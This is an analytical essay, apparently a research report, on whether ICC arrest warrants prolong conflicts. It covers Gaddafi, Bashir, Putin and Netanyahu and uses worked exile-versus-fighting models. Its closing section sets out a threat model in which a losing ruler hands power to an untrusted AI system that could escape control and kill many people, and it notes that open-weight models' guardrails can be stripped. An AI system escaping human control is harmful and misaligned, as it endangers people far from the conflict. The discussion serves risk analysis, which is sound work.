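This claim differs from Sands and Diehl's in that it doesn't depend on exile. An amnesty or a guaranteed refuge for Gaddafi would not have solved the problem it describes.

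The effect was probably modest. NATO's air support gave the rebels a stronger reason to expect victory than the ICC, which has no police force, could. Kersten also doubts that the NTC could have persuaded the militias doing the fighting to accept a compromise. The rebels were willing to let Gaddafi leave the country, so the ICC helped to block a settlement that kept him in Libya or in power, which the rebels would very likely have refused anyway.

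Others expected the court to shorten the war by turning Gaddafi's officials against him. Juan Cole, a historian of the Middle East, predicted that the warrants would encourage the elite in Tripoli to abandon him. Hana El Gallal, who helped set up the NTC, told Kersten that more people defected because they feared the court would name them too.

The timing gives this little support. Ministers, diplomats and generals began to defect within days of the uprising, and several of the most senior had left by the end of March, three months before the warrants. The referral might have influenced some of them, but so might the fear of dying on the losing side. Most of Gaddafi's closest allies stayed loyal throughout.

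### Why Ben Ali left and Gaddafi did not

Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali flew to Saudi Arabia on 14 January 2011, after about four weeks of protests. Krcmaric treats him and Gaddafi as a natural comparison. Ben Ali had refrained from using overwhelming force, so he could presumably expect little pressure on his host to extradite him, while Gaddafi could expect a great deal. The two men ruled neighboring countries and faced revolts in the same winter, so comparing them avoids some of the differences that make other comparisons doubtful.

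One very large difference remains between Ben Ali and Gaddafi, which is the force each could use. Tunisia's army was small and would not fight the protesters for Ben Ali, while Gaddafi had heavily armed brigades commanded by his sons and other loyalists. Ben Ali could not have chosen a civil war even if exile had been impossible. In the formula, his chance of winning had fallen close to zero, and a ruler in that position who wants to survive leaves even if exile is unsafe.

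Ben Ali may not have chosen exile. He later claimed through his lawyer that he had meant to take his family to safety and come straight back, and that his head of security had tricked him into boarding the plane. Fallen rulers have reasons to tell such stories, but if this one is true, his flight is very little evidence of how he valued exile.

Diehl thought Tunisians were lucky to have Ben Ali out of the way while they built a new political system. That is a good argument for letting rulers go into exile, but it isn't evidence that Gaddafi would have gone.

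Gaddafi could also see from Egypt that a leader who stepped down and stayed in his country might face trial there. Hosni Mubarak, whom the ICC had never charged, resigned on 11 February and stayed in Egypt, and by early June the authorities had set a date for his trial. Gaddafi would have known this by the time of the July proposals for him to retire quietly in Libya.

### The warrants for Bashir and the expulsion of aid agencies

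Bashir had ruled Sudan for almost twenty years, since a coup in 1989, when ICC judges issued their first warrant for him on 4 March 2009. They issued a second in July 2010. Together the warrants cover war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide in Darfur between 2003 and 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026).

Bashir's government responded within hours. It began expelling thirteen foreign aid agencies from northern Sudan and shut down three Sudanese organizations. It accused all of these groups of giving the court evidence, which they denied. UN officials estimated that the expelled agencies provided about half of the aid capacity in Darfur. Several returned later that year under slightly different names.

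The expulsion of aid groups from Sudan is the clearest effect of a warrant in either case. The government had harassed aid workers before, but the timing and its own accusations leave little doubt that the warrant prompted the expulsions. They had nothing to do with Bashir's wish to keep or give up power. He could not reach the judges, so he retaliated against people in Sudan. Research on exile and the length of wars can easily miss this kind of harm.

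### Whether fear of The Hague kept Bashir in office

International Crisis Group wrote in 2006, before the court had charged anyone over Darfur, that Bashir was concerned about the court's investigation. It thought this was one reason he opposed a UN peacekeeping force there, since UN troops might arrest members of his regime. It also warned that fear of prosecution can make such leaders entrench themselves.

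That is an informed outside interpretation of his motives, not testimony from him or his aides. The fear had limits, since he accepted a joint UN and African Union force in 2007. Once he was under a warrant himself, he treated the court with contempt in public, so his speeches are little help in judging how much he feared it.

Bashir's decisions to keep running for office are ambiguous evidence. He won in April 2010 with about 68% of the vote, after his main challengers had withdrawn. In 2013 he told an interviewer that he would not run again, but he ran in 2015 and won with about 94%. Fear of The Hague could explain why he changed his mind, because any successor could have improved relations with the West by handing him over. But he also had the ordinary reasons autocrats have for staying, and many of them have announced their retirement and then stayed in office. In 2018 his party backed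 him for another term, which would have required a constitutional amendment.

Mugabe held on to power as stubbornly as Bashir did, although no international court ever charged him. He ruled for 37 years, until his army forced him out in 2017 at the age of 93. In 2006, International Crisis Group mentioned him together with Bashir as a ruler who feared trial and was determined to avoid it. If that was right, the general threat of prosecution may partly explain his long rule, even though he never faced a warrant.

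Bashir carried out a peace agreement with southern Sudan even while under ICC warrants. The 2005 deal had ended the war with rebels there and promised the region a vote on independence. He let the vote go ahead in January 2011 and accepted the south's secession that July, though Sudan lost about three-quarters of its oil production. The agreement left him in office, so it did not expose him to arrest. It fits the view that a ruler under a warrant can still make peace if he doesn't have to step down. But his government was still fighting in Darfur, and in June 2011 it began another war in South Kordofan, where the governor, Ahmed Haroun, was also wanted by the ICC.

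Bashir could also travel, within limits. Chad and Kenya received him in 2010 although they were members of the ICC. His riskiest trip was to South Africa in June 2015, when a judge in Pretoria ordered the authorities to keep him in the country while a court considered his arrest. He flew out from a military base before the court ruled. If he had left office, he would not have had a government to fly him home.

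### A deferral in exchange for his departure

The early proposals for a deferral asked Bashir to change his policies rather than step down. After the prosecutor requested the first warrant in July 2008, France's president, Nicolas Sarkozy, indicated he might support a deferral if Sudan radically changed course in Darfur and removed Haroun from the government. In 2006, International Crisis Group had described a deferral as a last resort, for cases where the benefits of peace would clearly outweigh the harm to accountability.

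In January 2019, with protests spreading across Sudan, International Crisis Group suggested offering Bashir a deferral as an incentive to resign. By then he was 75 and had been under a warrant for almost ten years.

The proposal is evidence that well-informed people thought the warrants might be keeping Bashir in office. The Security Council never made the offer, so the proposal doesn't show whether they were right. The offer would also have been weak, because a deferral must be renewed every year and Bashir needed protection for life. He could have looked for a friendly country that was not a member of the court without the Council's help.

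### How Bashir's own generals removed him

The protests had begun in December 2018 over the price of bread and soon turned against Bashir. In February he declared a state of emergency. On 6 April a huge crowd gathered outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum and stayed, and some soldiers protected it from the security services. Hours before Bashir's removal, the head of the intelligence service reportedly assured him that the crowd was no threat. On 11 April the defense minister, Ahmed Awad Ibn Auf, announced that the army had removed Bashir and arrested him.

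The formula assumes that the ruler decides whether he leaves, but in Khartoum the generals decided, so Bashir never got to choose between exile and fighting on. A warrant may well have made him want to stay longer, but he could not stay once his commanders had turned on him.

It is uncertain whether Bashir would have risked fighting to stay in power if his army had obeyed him. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, commander of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the Janjaweed, later claimed that Bashir had been ready to kill protesters on an enormous scale. But Dagalo had good reason to present himself as the man who prevented a massacre. Less than two months after Bashir fell, Dagalo's own forces led an attack that killed more than a hundred people at the same protest camp.

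The warrants might have contributed to Bashir's fall by isolating Sudan, as supporters of the court argue about other rulers, though he stayed in power for ten years after the first one. Western leaders avoided meeting him, and he was an obstacle to better relations. But the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2017, while both warrants were in force, and the loss of the southern oil probably hurt the economy more than isolation did.

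### Why he is not in The Hague

The generals who took over had served Bashir, some of them in Darfur, and a trial in The Hague could have revealed evidence about their own conduct. Boston 25 News' *Sudan’s military again detains International Criminal Court fugitive Haroun, lawyers say* reports that they declined to hand him over.

In December 2019 a Sudanese court convicted Bashir of corruption. It sentenced him to two years, but Sudanese law bars courts from sending people over 70 to prison, according to Delo's *Baširja čaka Mednarodno kazensko sodišče v Haagu*. Prosecutors also charged him over the killing of protesters.

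His transfer then looked likely for a time. In February 2020, Sudan's transitional government, in which generals and civilians shared power, agreed in talks with Darfur rebels that everyone the court wanted should appear before it. A member of the ruling council announced this but gave no date, according to Media Indonesia's *Sudan Serahkan Bashir ke Pengadilan Internasional*. The government announced the handover again in August 2021, after a visit by the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, according to One News Page's *Sudan To Hand Bashir, Other Officials Wanted For Darfur War Crimes*. Two months later, the army seized full power.

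The army has been fighting the RSF since April 2023, which may give it another reason to keep Bashir. Members of his Islamist movement say they have helped the army advance, according to The National's *Sudan detains politician Ahmed Haroun wanted by ICC* (2026), and the generals may not want to offend them. But the generals do not protect all of Bashir's associates. Haroun walked out of prison during the war and went into hiding, and in November 2026 the army reportedly arrested him again, a day after he gave his first public interview in years.

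Sudan is not a member of the ICC, but the Security Council's 2005 referral obliges it to cooperate. The court's judges have reported to the Council several failures to arrest Darfur suspects, and Human Rights Watch notes that the Council has never acted to enforce those findings. The only suspect from the government's side to have stood trial is the militia leader Ali Kushayb, who gave himself up and received a 20-year sentence.

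As of mid-November 2026, Human Rights Watch believed that Bashir was still in custody in Khartoum state, and the media reported that he was at the Alia military hospital in Omdurman. The army had given initial approval on 30 September for him to seek medical treatment abroad, but he had not yet left. If he goes to a country that is not a member of the court and stays there, he will be in exile more than seven years after losing power, with both warrants still in force.

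## Putin since 2023 and Netanyahu since 2024

Muammar Gaddafi was losing a war when ICC judges issued a warrant for him. Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu were much safer. Each led a strong state whose army obeyed him, and no foreign government was looking for a country to take him in. If warrants prolong wars by closing off exile, these warrants should have had little effect on how long either man fought.

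### What the claim predicts for a secure ruler

In the earlier worked example, a warrant changes the decision only for a ruler who puts his chance of winning between 26% and 48%. A ruler who puts it at 80% refuses exile with or without a warrant. The claim that warrants make leaders fight on and the claim that warrants never matter therefore both predict that Putin and Netanyahu would carry on much as before. Their cases can test the argument about exile only if one of them gets into serious trouble.

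A warrant might still make a secure ruler keep fighting a war abroad or cling to office at home. Gaddafi had to fight to stay in office, because the rebels were trying to remove him. Putin could end the war in Ukraine and remain president, and Netanyahu could agree to a ceasefire in Gaza and remain prime minister for as long as his coalition held. A peace that leaves a ruler in office brings him no closer to trial in The Hague, so fear of the court gives him a reason to fight on only if he expects peace to force him out.

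Whether a warrant makes a leader cling to office depends on how much he trusts the next government not to hand him over. In the earlier example, a 30% chance that a successor would do so cut the value of retirement at home from 0.6 to 0.45. A 5% chance would cut it only to 0.575, so the warrant would hardly affect his decision.

### Where Putin could no longer go

Judges issued the warrant for Putin on 17 March 2023. It accuses him of responsibility for illegally removing Ukrainian children to Russia from areas its army had occupied, which is a war crime. They issued another the same day for Maria Lvova-Belova, his commissioner for children's rights. The judges kept the text secret but announced the warrants, partly because they hoped publicity would help prevent further crimes. Russia called the decision void and opened criminal cases against the court's prosecutor and several judges.

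The warrant soon affected Putin's travel. South Africa, an ICC member, was to host a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in August 2023. President Cyril Ramaphosa told a South African court that Russia would treat an arrest as a declaration of war. In July his office announced that Putin would stay away by mutual agreement, and Putin addressed the summit by video. He also missed the 2025 BRICS summit in Brazil, another ICC member. His aide Yuri Ushakov cited the warrant and said Brazil had been unable to take a clear position on it.

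Putin visited Mongolia in September 2024 and Tajikistan in October 2025, although both are members of the court. Mongolia buys most of its fuel from Russia, and Tajikistan is a military ally that hosts a Russian base. Neither was likely to arrest him, and the court's findings against them came too late to affect him. South Africa was riskier because its judges had tried to stop Omar al-Bashir from leaving in 2015. Putin has travelled freely to countries that aren't members, including the United States, where he met President Trump in Alaska in August 2025.

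The court's June 2026 ruling on peace talks matters for meetings in member states, but leaders have found other places to meet. In October 2025 Trump announced a summit with Putin in Budapest. Hungary was still a member of the court, and its government promised to let Putin in. Trump called off the meeting within days because he expected it to achieve nothing.

### Whether the warrant changed the war in Ukraine

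Putin's war aims grew most in 2022, before the March 2023 warrant could have hardened them. That spring, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators in Istanbul discussed a settlement based on Ukrainian neutrality. In September, Putin called up 300,000 reservists and declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including land his army did not hold. When he set out his terms in June 2024, fifteen months after the warrant, he demanded that Ukraine withdraw from those four regions and give up joining NATO. The territorial demand followed from the 2022 annexations.

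Putin's readiness to negotiate is harder to judge. In May 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, offered to meet him in Turkey, but Putin sent a delegation instead of going himself. Turkey is not a member of the court and had no duty to arrest him, so the warrant is a poor explanation for his absence. Ukraine's reluctance to deal with Putin also began before the warrant. Zelensky signed a decree ruling out talks with him in October 2022, five months before the judges acted, and the warrant did not stop Zelensky from seeking a meeting in 2025.

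Some reasons to expect Putin to fight on did not involve the court. Hein Goemans, whose work on the First World War appears earlier, told The New Yorker in September 2022 that he feared Putin would gamble for resurrection if the war went badly, because of what defeat would do to Putin inside Russia.

A warrant could also prolong a war by making peace less rewarding. If Putin signs a settlement and the warrant stays, he still cannot visit most of Europe, and European leaders will find it awkward to receive him. There is a little evidence that this bothers him. IsraelInfo's *Почти невыездной премьер* quotes Trump telling reporters on 20 November 2026 that "Putin especially is not happy" with the court. The amnesty clause in the American draft peace plan a year earlier also suggests that someone thought legal protection worth offering. But Putin could dislike the warrant and still refuse to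 give up territory to be rid of it, if he valued the territory more.

On this evidence, the warrant has kept Putin from making several trips and embarrassed him somewhat, but it has had no visible effect on his war aims. The war might still have ended sooner without it. If so, the warrant probably prolonged the war by making peace less rewarding for him rather than by limiting where he could go into exile, since he has not needed to flee.

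### How Russian law protects a former president

Before the ICC issued a warrant for him in 2023, Putin had already arranged to be able to stay in office and to be protected if he left. In 2020 he changed the constitution so that his earlier terms no longer counted toward the limit, which lets him stay until 2036. A law he signed that December gives former presidents immunity for life, and police cannot detain, search or question them. Lifting the immunity requires the lower house of parliament to accuse the former president of treason or another grave crime, Russia's two highest courts to give supporting opinions, and the upper house to agree. The constitution also forbids the extradition of Russian citizens.

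These changes came more than two years before the warrant, so it cannot explain them. They suggest that Putin, or the people drafting laws for him, took the risk of punishment after office seriously. Putin knew how a promise of immunity could work. On 31 December 1999, his first day as acting president, he signed a decree protecting his predecessor, Boris Yeltsin, from prosecution, and Yeltsin lived undisturbed in Russia until his death in 2007.

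A hostile successor could change the law or ignore it. Yugoslavia's constitution also banned the extradition of citizens, but Serbia's government sent Slobodan Milošević to The Hague anyway when it badly wanted foreign aid. Because of the warrant, a future Russian president could similarly offer to hand Putin over in exchange for the lifting of Western sanctions. Putin may therefore be somewhat more determined to stay in office, or to choose his successor carefully. His re-election in March 2024 is not evidence of this, because he had cleared the way for it in 2020, before the warrant was issued.

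Yevgeny Prigozhin's mutiny in June 2023 was the closest Putin has come to danger since the warrant. Prigozhin led Wagner, a private army, and marched part of it toward Moscow before accepting a deal. He was complaining about the generals running the war. If the warrant had convinced powerful Russians that Putin had no future, they could have said so then, but the senior officials who spoke publicly backed Putin.

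### The charges against Netanyahu and Israel's objections

The judges issued the warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, on 21 November 2024. According to IsraelInfo, the warrants cover 8 October 2023 to 20 May 2024. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that both men had used starvation as a method of warfare, which is a war crime, and had committed the crimes against humanity of murder, persecution and other inhumane acts. They also held the two men responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians. They rejected the prosecutor's request to add extermination, and he had not requested a genocide charge.

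A third warrant named Mohammed Deif, the military commander of Hamas. The court closed his case after Hamas confirmed his death in January 2025. Netanyahu denies the charges and has called the decision antisemitic.

Israel argues that the court has no jurisdiction because Israel never joined and because Palestine, which did join, is not a state with authority over Israelis. Judges dismissed this objection the day they issued the warrants. In April 2025 the appeals judges ruled that the dismissal was a mistake and told the lower chamber to examine the arguments properly. Israel then asked the court to cancel the warrants in the meantime. The judges refused in July and later refused permission to appeal, according to TRT World's *ICC rejects Israel's appeal bid over arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant*. At that point they had still not decided whether the court had jurisdiction.

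Israel also argued that the war after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was a new situation, so the prosecutor should have notified it again and given its own courts a chance to act. In December 2025 the appeals judges disagreed, holding that the conflict involved the same territories and parties as the investigation opened in 2021, as TRT World's *ICC rejects Israel's bid to block Gaza probe* explains. Israel can still argue later, under their judgment, that its courts are dealing with a particular case.

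In July 2026 the member states removed the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies. Israel's foreign minister demanded that the court cancel the warrants, claiming that Khan had sought them to distract from his conduct. *إسرائيل توظف عزل كريم خان للطعن في مذكرتي اعتقال نتنياهو وغالانت* (Arnaout, 2026) points out that Khan's removal did not cancel the warrants, because judges had examined the evidence and issued them.

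But the case has barely moved. A month after Khan's removal and 21 months after the warrants, Opinio Juris' *When Will the OTP Seek to Confirm the Charges* (2026) noted that the deputy prosecutors had given no sign that they would ask judges to confirm the charges. They could ask for a hearing without Netanyahu present, like the one the court held for Joseph Kony in 2025.

### Ceasefires under the warrant

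Netanyahu's government agreed to a ceasefire with Hezbollah in Lebanon that began on 27 November 2024, six days after the judges issued a warrant for his arrest. A truce with Hamas began in Gaza in January 2025 and lasted until Israel resumed large-scale strikes in March. Another took effect on 10 October 2025, under a plan Trump had promoted. TRT World reports that Israeli attacks continued despite this truce, so it's safer to call it a large reduction in fighting than a peace.

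The warrant did not prevent these deals. None of them exposed Netanyahu to arrest, and all of them left him in office, as the agreement with southern Sudan had left Bashir.

The October ceasefire doesn't prove that the warrant was harmless, because it might have come sooner without the warrant. At most, the warrant can account for the 323 days between its issue and that ceasefire, which included two months of truce. Netanyahu's coalition better explains the fighting in that period. The far-right minister Itamar Ben-Gvir took his party out of the government when the January truce began and brought it back when the strikes resumed. Another far-right minister, Bezalel Smotrich, had threatened to bring the government down if the war did not continue. If Netanyahu prolonged the war to stay in power, he had to satisfy these two men, who would have made the same demands even if the court had never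 acted.

### The corruption trial

Netanyahu would have had a personal reason to hold on to office even without the ICC warrant. In 2019, five years before it was issued, Israeli prosecutors charged him with fraud and breach of trust in three cases, and with bribery in one of them. He denies the charges. Israel has already imprisoned one former prime minister, Ehud Olmert, who served two-thirds of a 27-month sentence for corruption.

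Being prime minister has helped Netanyahu manage the trial. He testified at 98 sessions over about a year and a half, and often cited diplomatic or security business when he asked judges to postpone or shorten them. Digi24 (2026), relaying an analysis by The Washington Post, also reports that he asked for a presidential pardon in late 2025 without admitting guilt. President Isaac Herzog says he will consider it only after the two sides have exhausted the chances of a plea deal. When he was previously in opposition, Netanyahu turned down a deal that would have barred him from public office for seven years.

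That refusal strongly suggests that he values office highly, because there was no warrant against him at the time and retiring could have reduced his risk of prison.

The danger to Netanyahu at home has recently receded. On 25 November 2026 the trial judges advised prosecutors, without issuing a ruling, to drop the bribery case and reconsider a second one (Karni and Liebermann, *Netanyahu gets major legal boost as court casts doubt on corruption case*). Four days later his lawyers agreed for the first time to join talks under Herzog on ending the trial (Benson 2026, *Netanyahu agrees to mediation talks to end corruption trial*).

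In between, on 28 November, Netanyahu offered to let his main rival serve as prime minister before him. If he had been staying in office mostly because of the trial, one would expect him to become more willing to step aside when the judges cast doubt on the charges. The warrant had not changed that week, so it cannot explain the offer. But he had lost an election a month before and was running out of ways to stay in office.

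### The election of October 2026

Israelis voted on 27 October 2026. Netanyahu's party, Likud, came first with 27 seats, but his bloc won only 53 of the 120 seats in parliament. The four-party bloc that includes Yashar, led by former army chief Gadi Eisenkot, won 48, and two Arab-led parties won the remaining 19. In talks with President Herzog, parties with 67 seats recommended Eisenkot as prime minister and parties with 46 recommended Netanyahu, according to Business Today's *Netanyahu out?* (2026).

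On 8 November Herzog gave Eisenkot 28 days to form a government. Eisenkot does not need 61 votes, because a government can take office if more members vote for it than against it. *Build your own coalition* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes one way Eisenkot's bloc could win by 48 votes to 46, if both Arab-led parties and the seven members of United Torah Judaism, an ultra-Orthodox party, abstain.

Former prime minister Naftali Bennett, one of Eisenkot's partners, then refused to support a government that relied on the larger Arab-led party. The six other lawmakers from Bennett's party stayed with Eisenkot. The Straits Times' *Gadi Eisenkot on cusp of new Israel government after torpedo attempt backfires* describes how this helped restart the talks with United Torah Judaism.

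As of 4 December, Eisenkot had no agreement and Netanyahu was still caretaker prime minister. Eisenkot's time runs out on 6 December unless Herzog extends it by up to two weeks. If Eisenkot fails, Herzog may give someone else a turn, possibly Netanyahu, or the country may face another election.

Netanyahu has alleged irregularities in the vote without substantiating them and called for resistance to a coalition that depends on Arab-led parties. About 2,000 people protested outside parliament. Asianet Newsable's *Eisenkot Stays Committed to Government Formation Despite New Hurdles* reports that Eisenkot accuses him of failing to accept the result. Netanyahu's offer to go second may also have been less generous than it sounded. The Times of Israel's *Eisenkot-Netanyahu unity talks said to collapse, no further meetings planned* cites a report that he wanted to remain in charge for an unspecified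 period first, to oversee a possible operation involving Iran.

Netanyahu behaved in much the same way in 2021, before the warrant. He was already on trial in Israel, but the ICC had only just opened its investigation and had named nobody. He claimed that his opponents were committing the greatest election fraud in the country's history, and he offered another politician, Gideon Sa'ar, the first turn as prime minister. He left office when parliament approved a new government by 60 votes to 59. Comparing the same man before and after the warrant avoids many of the differences that make rulers hard to compare with each other. So far the comparison shows no added effect from the warrant, but that would change if he lost a vote in parliament and refused to leave.

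### What Netanyahu would lose with his office

Within a week of the warrants, France cited Netanyahu's personal immunity as a serving prime minister, an argument that the ICC's judges reject. *The court that forgot the law*, a JNS opinion article hostile to the ICC, defends that argument by citing a 2002 judgment in which the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, upheld the immunity of a serving foreign minister.

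If Netanyahu left office, a government that did not want to arrest him would have a weaker argument for refusing. Former leaders keep a narrower immunity for official acts, but states disagree about whether it covers war crimes. Arresting him would also be easier for the host country because he would no longer be another country's head of government. He was already careful while in office, and in September 2025 his plane took a longer route to New York that avoided most European airspace.

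Some of the jobs under discussion in Israel would restore the protection, but others might not. Netanyahu offered to go second in a rotation agreement with Eisenkot. He would begin as "alternate prime minister", and it's unclear whether foreign courts would treat the holder of that post as a head of government. His willingness to take this legal risk suggests that he either thought it was small or did not expect Eisenkot to accept.

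Digi24 also describes a plan under which Netanyahu would become Israel's president, a mostly ceremonial post. Israeli law would protect him from prosecution at home for the seven-year term, and as a serving head of state he would keep his personal immunity abroad. Some analysts think this could persuade him to give up the premiership. Parliament would have to bring forward the presidential election, and opponents would probably challenge the plan in Israel's Supreme Court.

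Even as a private citizen, Netanyahu would have little reason to fear a transfer to The Hague. Israel is not a member of the court, and the warrants are unpopular across most of its political spectrum. Eisenkot was an observer in the war cabinet for most of the period the charges cover. The court has not accused him of anything, but he would have an obvious reason not to help a case about that cabinet's decisions. By Nalepa and Powell's reasoning about dictators and their opponents, that would make any promise he made to protect Netanyahu more believable.

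The warrant would keep Netanyahu out of much of the world in retirement, while the corruption trial could put him in prison. Prorok's condition, that the court matters most where leaders have little to fear at home, only partly fits him. At home he risks prison rather than death, and that risk may now be shrinking. If the trial ends in a deal, the warrant will become the larger of his two legal problems.

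### The American sanctions on the court

A ruler will take a warrant less seriously if he expects the court to collapse. On 9 October 2026 the United States, which had already sanctioned 13 of the court's judges and prosecutors, announced sanctions on the whole court. The new sanctions would freeze its assets in the United States and ban Americans from dealing with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple the court if it did not address American concerns, but he made no specific demands, according to Anews' *US threatens to dismantle war crimes court with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

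Rubio spoke mostly about protecting Americans. Trump had been more direct in July, when he said Rubio was "trying to defend Bibi [Netanyahu] and various other people", according to A News. Netanyahu thanked both men for the sanctions. The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026) notes that Rubio left room for member states to negotiate before the measures take effect in April 2027.

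The sanctions could do serious damage well beyond the United States. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that foreign banks may refuse to serve the court for fear of losing access to the American banking system. Human Rights Watch and three other organizations sued in August to strike down the legal basis for such sanctions. *US targets ICC after former judge wins Nobel Peace Prize* (2026) reports that the court has spent months preparing. It has moved its computers from Microsoft to open-source software and made new arrangements for banking and health insurance. Its registrar has asked the European Union for a law to shield European companies from the sanctions.

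Most of the court's members have publicly defended it, but their statements do not oblige them to arrest anyone. In February 2025, after Trump ordered the first sanctions of his second term, 79 of the 125 members signed a statement supporting the court, and Italy was among those that did not, according to LB.ua's *Група з 79 країн висловила підтримку Міжнародному кримінальному суду* (2025). In October 2026 Italy joined seven other governments, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, in regretting the new measures.

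Sanctions do not cancel the warrants or the members' duty to carry them out. The Philippine authorities handed over Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025, a month after Trump's order, because his successor's government was willing to do so. A former ruler whose successors dislike him still risks being handed over, as long as the court can pay its staff and keep a courtroom open.

American protection may also not last as long as a warrant. Trump sanctioned ICC officials in his first term, and Joe Biden lifted the sanctions. Trump's current term ends in January 2029. A leader who retired in 2027 because he trusted Washington to keep the court weak would depend on several later presidents to do the same.

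### The declaration at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit* quotes its clause on the court, which calls state consent and "respect for immunities of State officials" matters "of paramount importance". The declaration does not mention Ukraine, and IBTimes UK reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

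The declaration matters more as a signal to governments deciding whom to receive. A small country that hosts Putin can now point out that three of the five permanent members of the Security Council share its view of immunity. The Council was never likely to punish such a host, because Russia has a veto. But a host might also have worried about American displeasure, and that worry has largely gone. Britain, France and the rest of the court's members have not changed their legal position, so Putin would still risk arrest in Paris or Berlin.

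### Whether a weaker court sets a weaker trap

If warrants keep rulers fighting by making exile unsafe, anything that makes the court less frightening should make it easier for them to leave. The table uses the values from the earlier example, 0.5 for safe exile and 0.1 for a trial. The middle row covers a hypothetical case in which the American campaign raises a wanted ruler's confidence in exile from 40% to 70%, an invented figure. The last column is for a ruler who has not yet committed a massacre and still has a 95% chance of safe exile. It shows how likely a massacre must be to save him before he gains by ordering one.

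| The court | Chance that a wanted ruler's exile stays safe | He fights on if his chance of winning is above | A first massacre pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little feared | 95% | 48% | 0% |
| Weakened | 70% | 38% | 16% |
| Feared, as in the earlier example | 40% | 26% | 30% |

Weakening the court removes just over half of the trap, since the threshold for fighting on recovers 12 of the 22 points it had lost, and almost half of the deterrent. If warrants prolong wars, the sanctions therefore have the benefit of making it easier for leaders to step down, but if the court prevents massacres, they have the drawback of making massacres more likely.

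Immunity for serving leaders, unlike a general weakening, would end the day a wanted president stepped down. Until then, he could travel and be received abroad. In the earlier example, isolation under a warrant reduced the value of power to 0.8, and the ruler needed about a 33% chance of winning before he would fight on. If immunity restores the full value of office and leaves exile as dangerous as before, he will fight on at 26%. The declaration is unclear about whether it means this personal immunity or the narrower kind that outlasts office. Some of the court's members have proposed adopting only personal immunity, which would make office more comfortable for a wanted ruler without making it safer to leave.

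## What this implies for leaders tempted by a desperate AI gamble

No published study seems to test whether an ICC warrant makes a ruler more willing to rely on a dangerous AI system, and there is no known case of a losing ruler doing so. The argument here is an inference that extends the earlier reasoning about exile, with all its weaknesses, and adds assumptions about what AI could do for such a ruler.

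The concern is that a losing leader might give real power to an untrusted AI system, meaning one that nobody has shown will obey the people who deploy it, in the hope of reversing his defeat. He might let it control his drones, for example, or attack his enemies' computer networks without restrictions.

### The worked example with an AI system added

In the earlier example, a leader whose exile is 95% safe fights on if his chance of winning is above 48%. If a warrant cuts that safety to 40%, he fights on if his chance is above 26%. Suppose he has a 15% chance of winning by ordinary means, so he leaves in both cases. Now suppose an untrusted AI system would raise his chance to 30%, and he would have no time to flee if it failed.

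| | 15% chance, by ordinary means | 30% chance, with the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Exile 95% safe | Leaves | Leaves |
| Exile 40% safe | Leaves | Stays and uses the system |

The warrant and the AI system together keep this leader in the war, though neither would alone. Studies of past wars can't detect this effect, because the rulers in those wars had no AI system to turn to.

With these values, the AI system changes his decision only if he thinks the chance that exile is safe is between 12.5% and 50%. Above that range he leaves even if he has the system, and below it he would fight on even without it.

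Whether the warrant is what makes him fight on depends on how good the system is. If the general threat of prosecution had already lowered his threshold for gambling to 34%, he would still leave. The warrant would then lower it to 26%, and he would gamble. But a better system that gave him a 36% chance would keep him fighting without a warrant, and one that gave him a 50% chance would do so even if exile were 95% safe.

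Leaders who would have fought on anyway also have a reason to use such a system, since it improves their odds. Warrants might therefore lead to more AI gambles, but they would probably not cause most of them.

### The harm he has no reason to count

An AI system that escaped human control could hurt people far from the war. Suppose the leader's gamble has a 30% chance of victory, a 65% chance of ordinary defeat and a 5% chance that the system escapes and kills a million people. The risk of escape amounts to 50,000 expected deaths, and the leader accepts it to get a gamble worth 0.30 to him instead of an exile worth 0.26.

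If the leader cares only about his own fate, defeat and the AI's escape are both worth 0 to him, so swapping their probabilities wouldn't change his choice. He would even accept a 74% chance of losing control of the system if the other 26% was victory. Making exile 95% safe would lower the risk he accepts only to 52%. He would demand better odds of winning, but safe exile would give him no reason to care what happens to anyone else.

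The closest published argument is about states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. It compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and contrasts it with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton gave when asked, before the first atomic test, how large a risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable.

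An appeal to the national interest might restrain officials who fear for their country. It gives a cornered ruler little reason to stop, because he fears for himself and his country may be better off if he loses.

The example may make the ruler too callous, since he may have children or care how his country will remember him. On the scale where power is worth 1 and defeat 0, a 5% risk of an AI escape is enough to make him leave if he rates an escape below −0.8. If he thinks the risk is only 1%, he would leave only if he rates an escape below −4. A ruler with some concern for other people could therefore still gamble because he underestimates the risk.

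### Whether he could get a capable system

AI companies run their most capable systems on computers they control and can cut off a customer. A wanted ruler would more likely use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its developer publishes the trained parameters. The developer cannot take it back, and users can remove its guardrails, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

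These models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open model at the time was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a broader index of abilities, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025.

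Government testers examined an earlier version, GLM-5.2. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that it trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" in this field than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be right, because closed models had just improved so quickly that a lag of a few months could mean a large gap.

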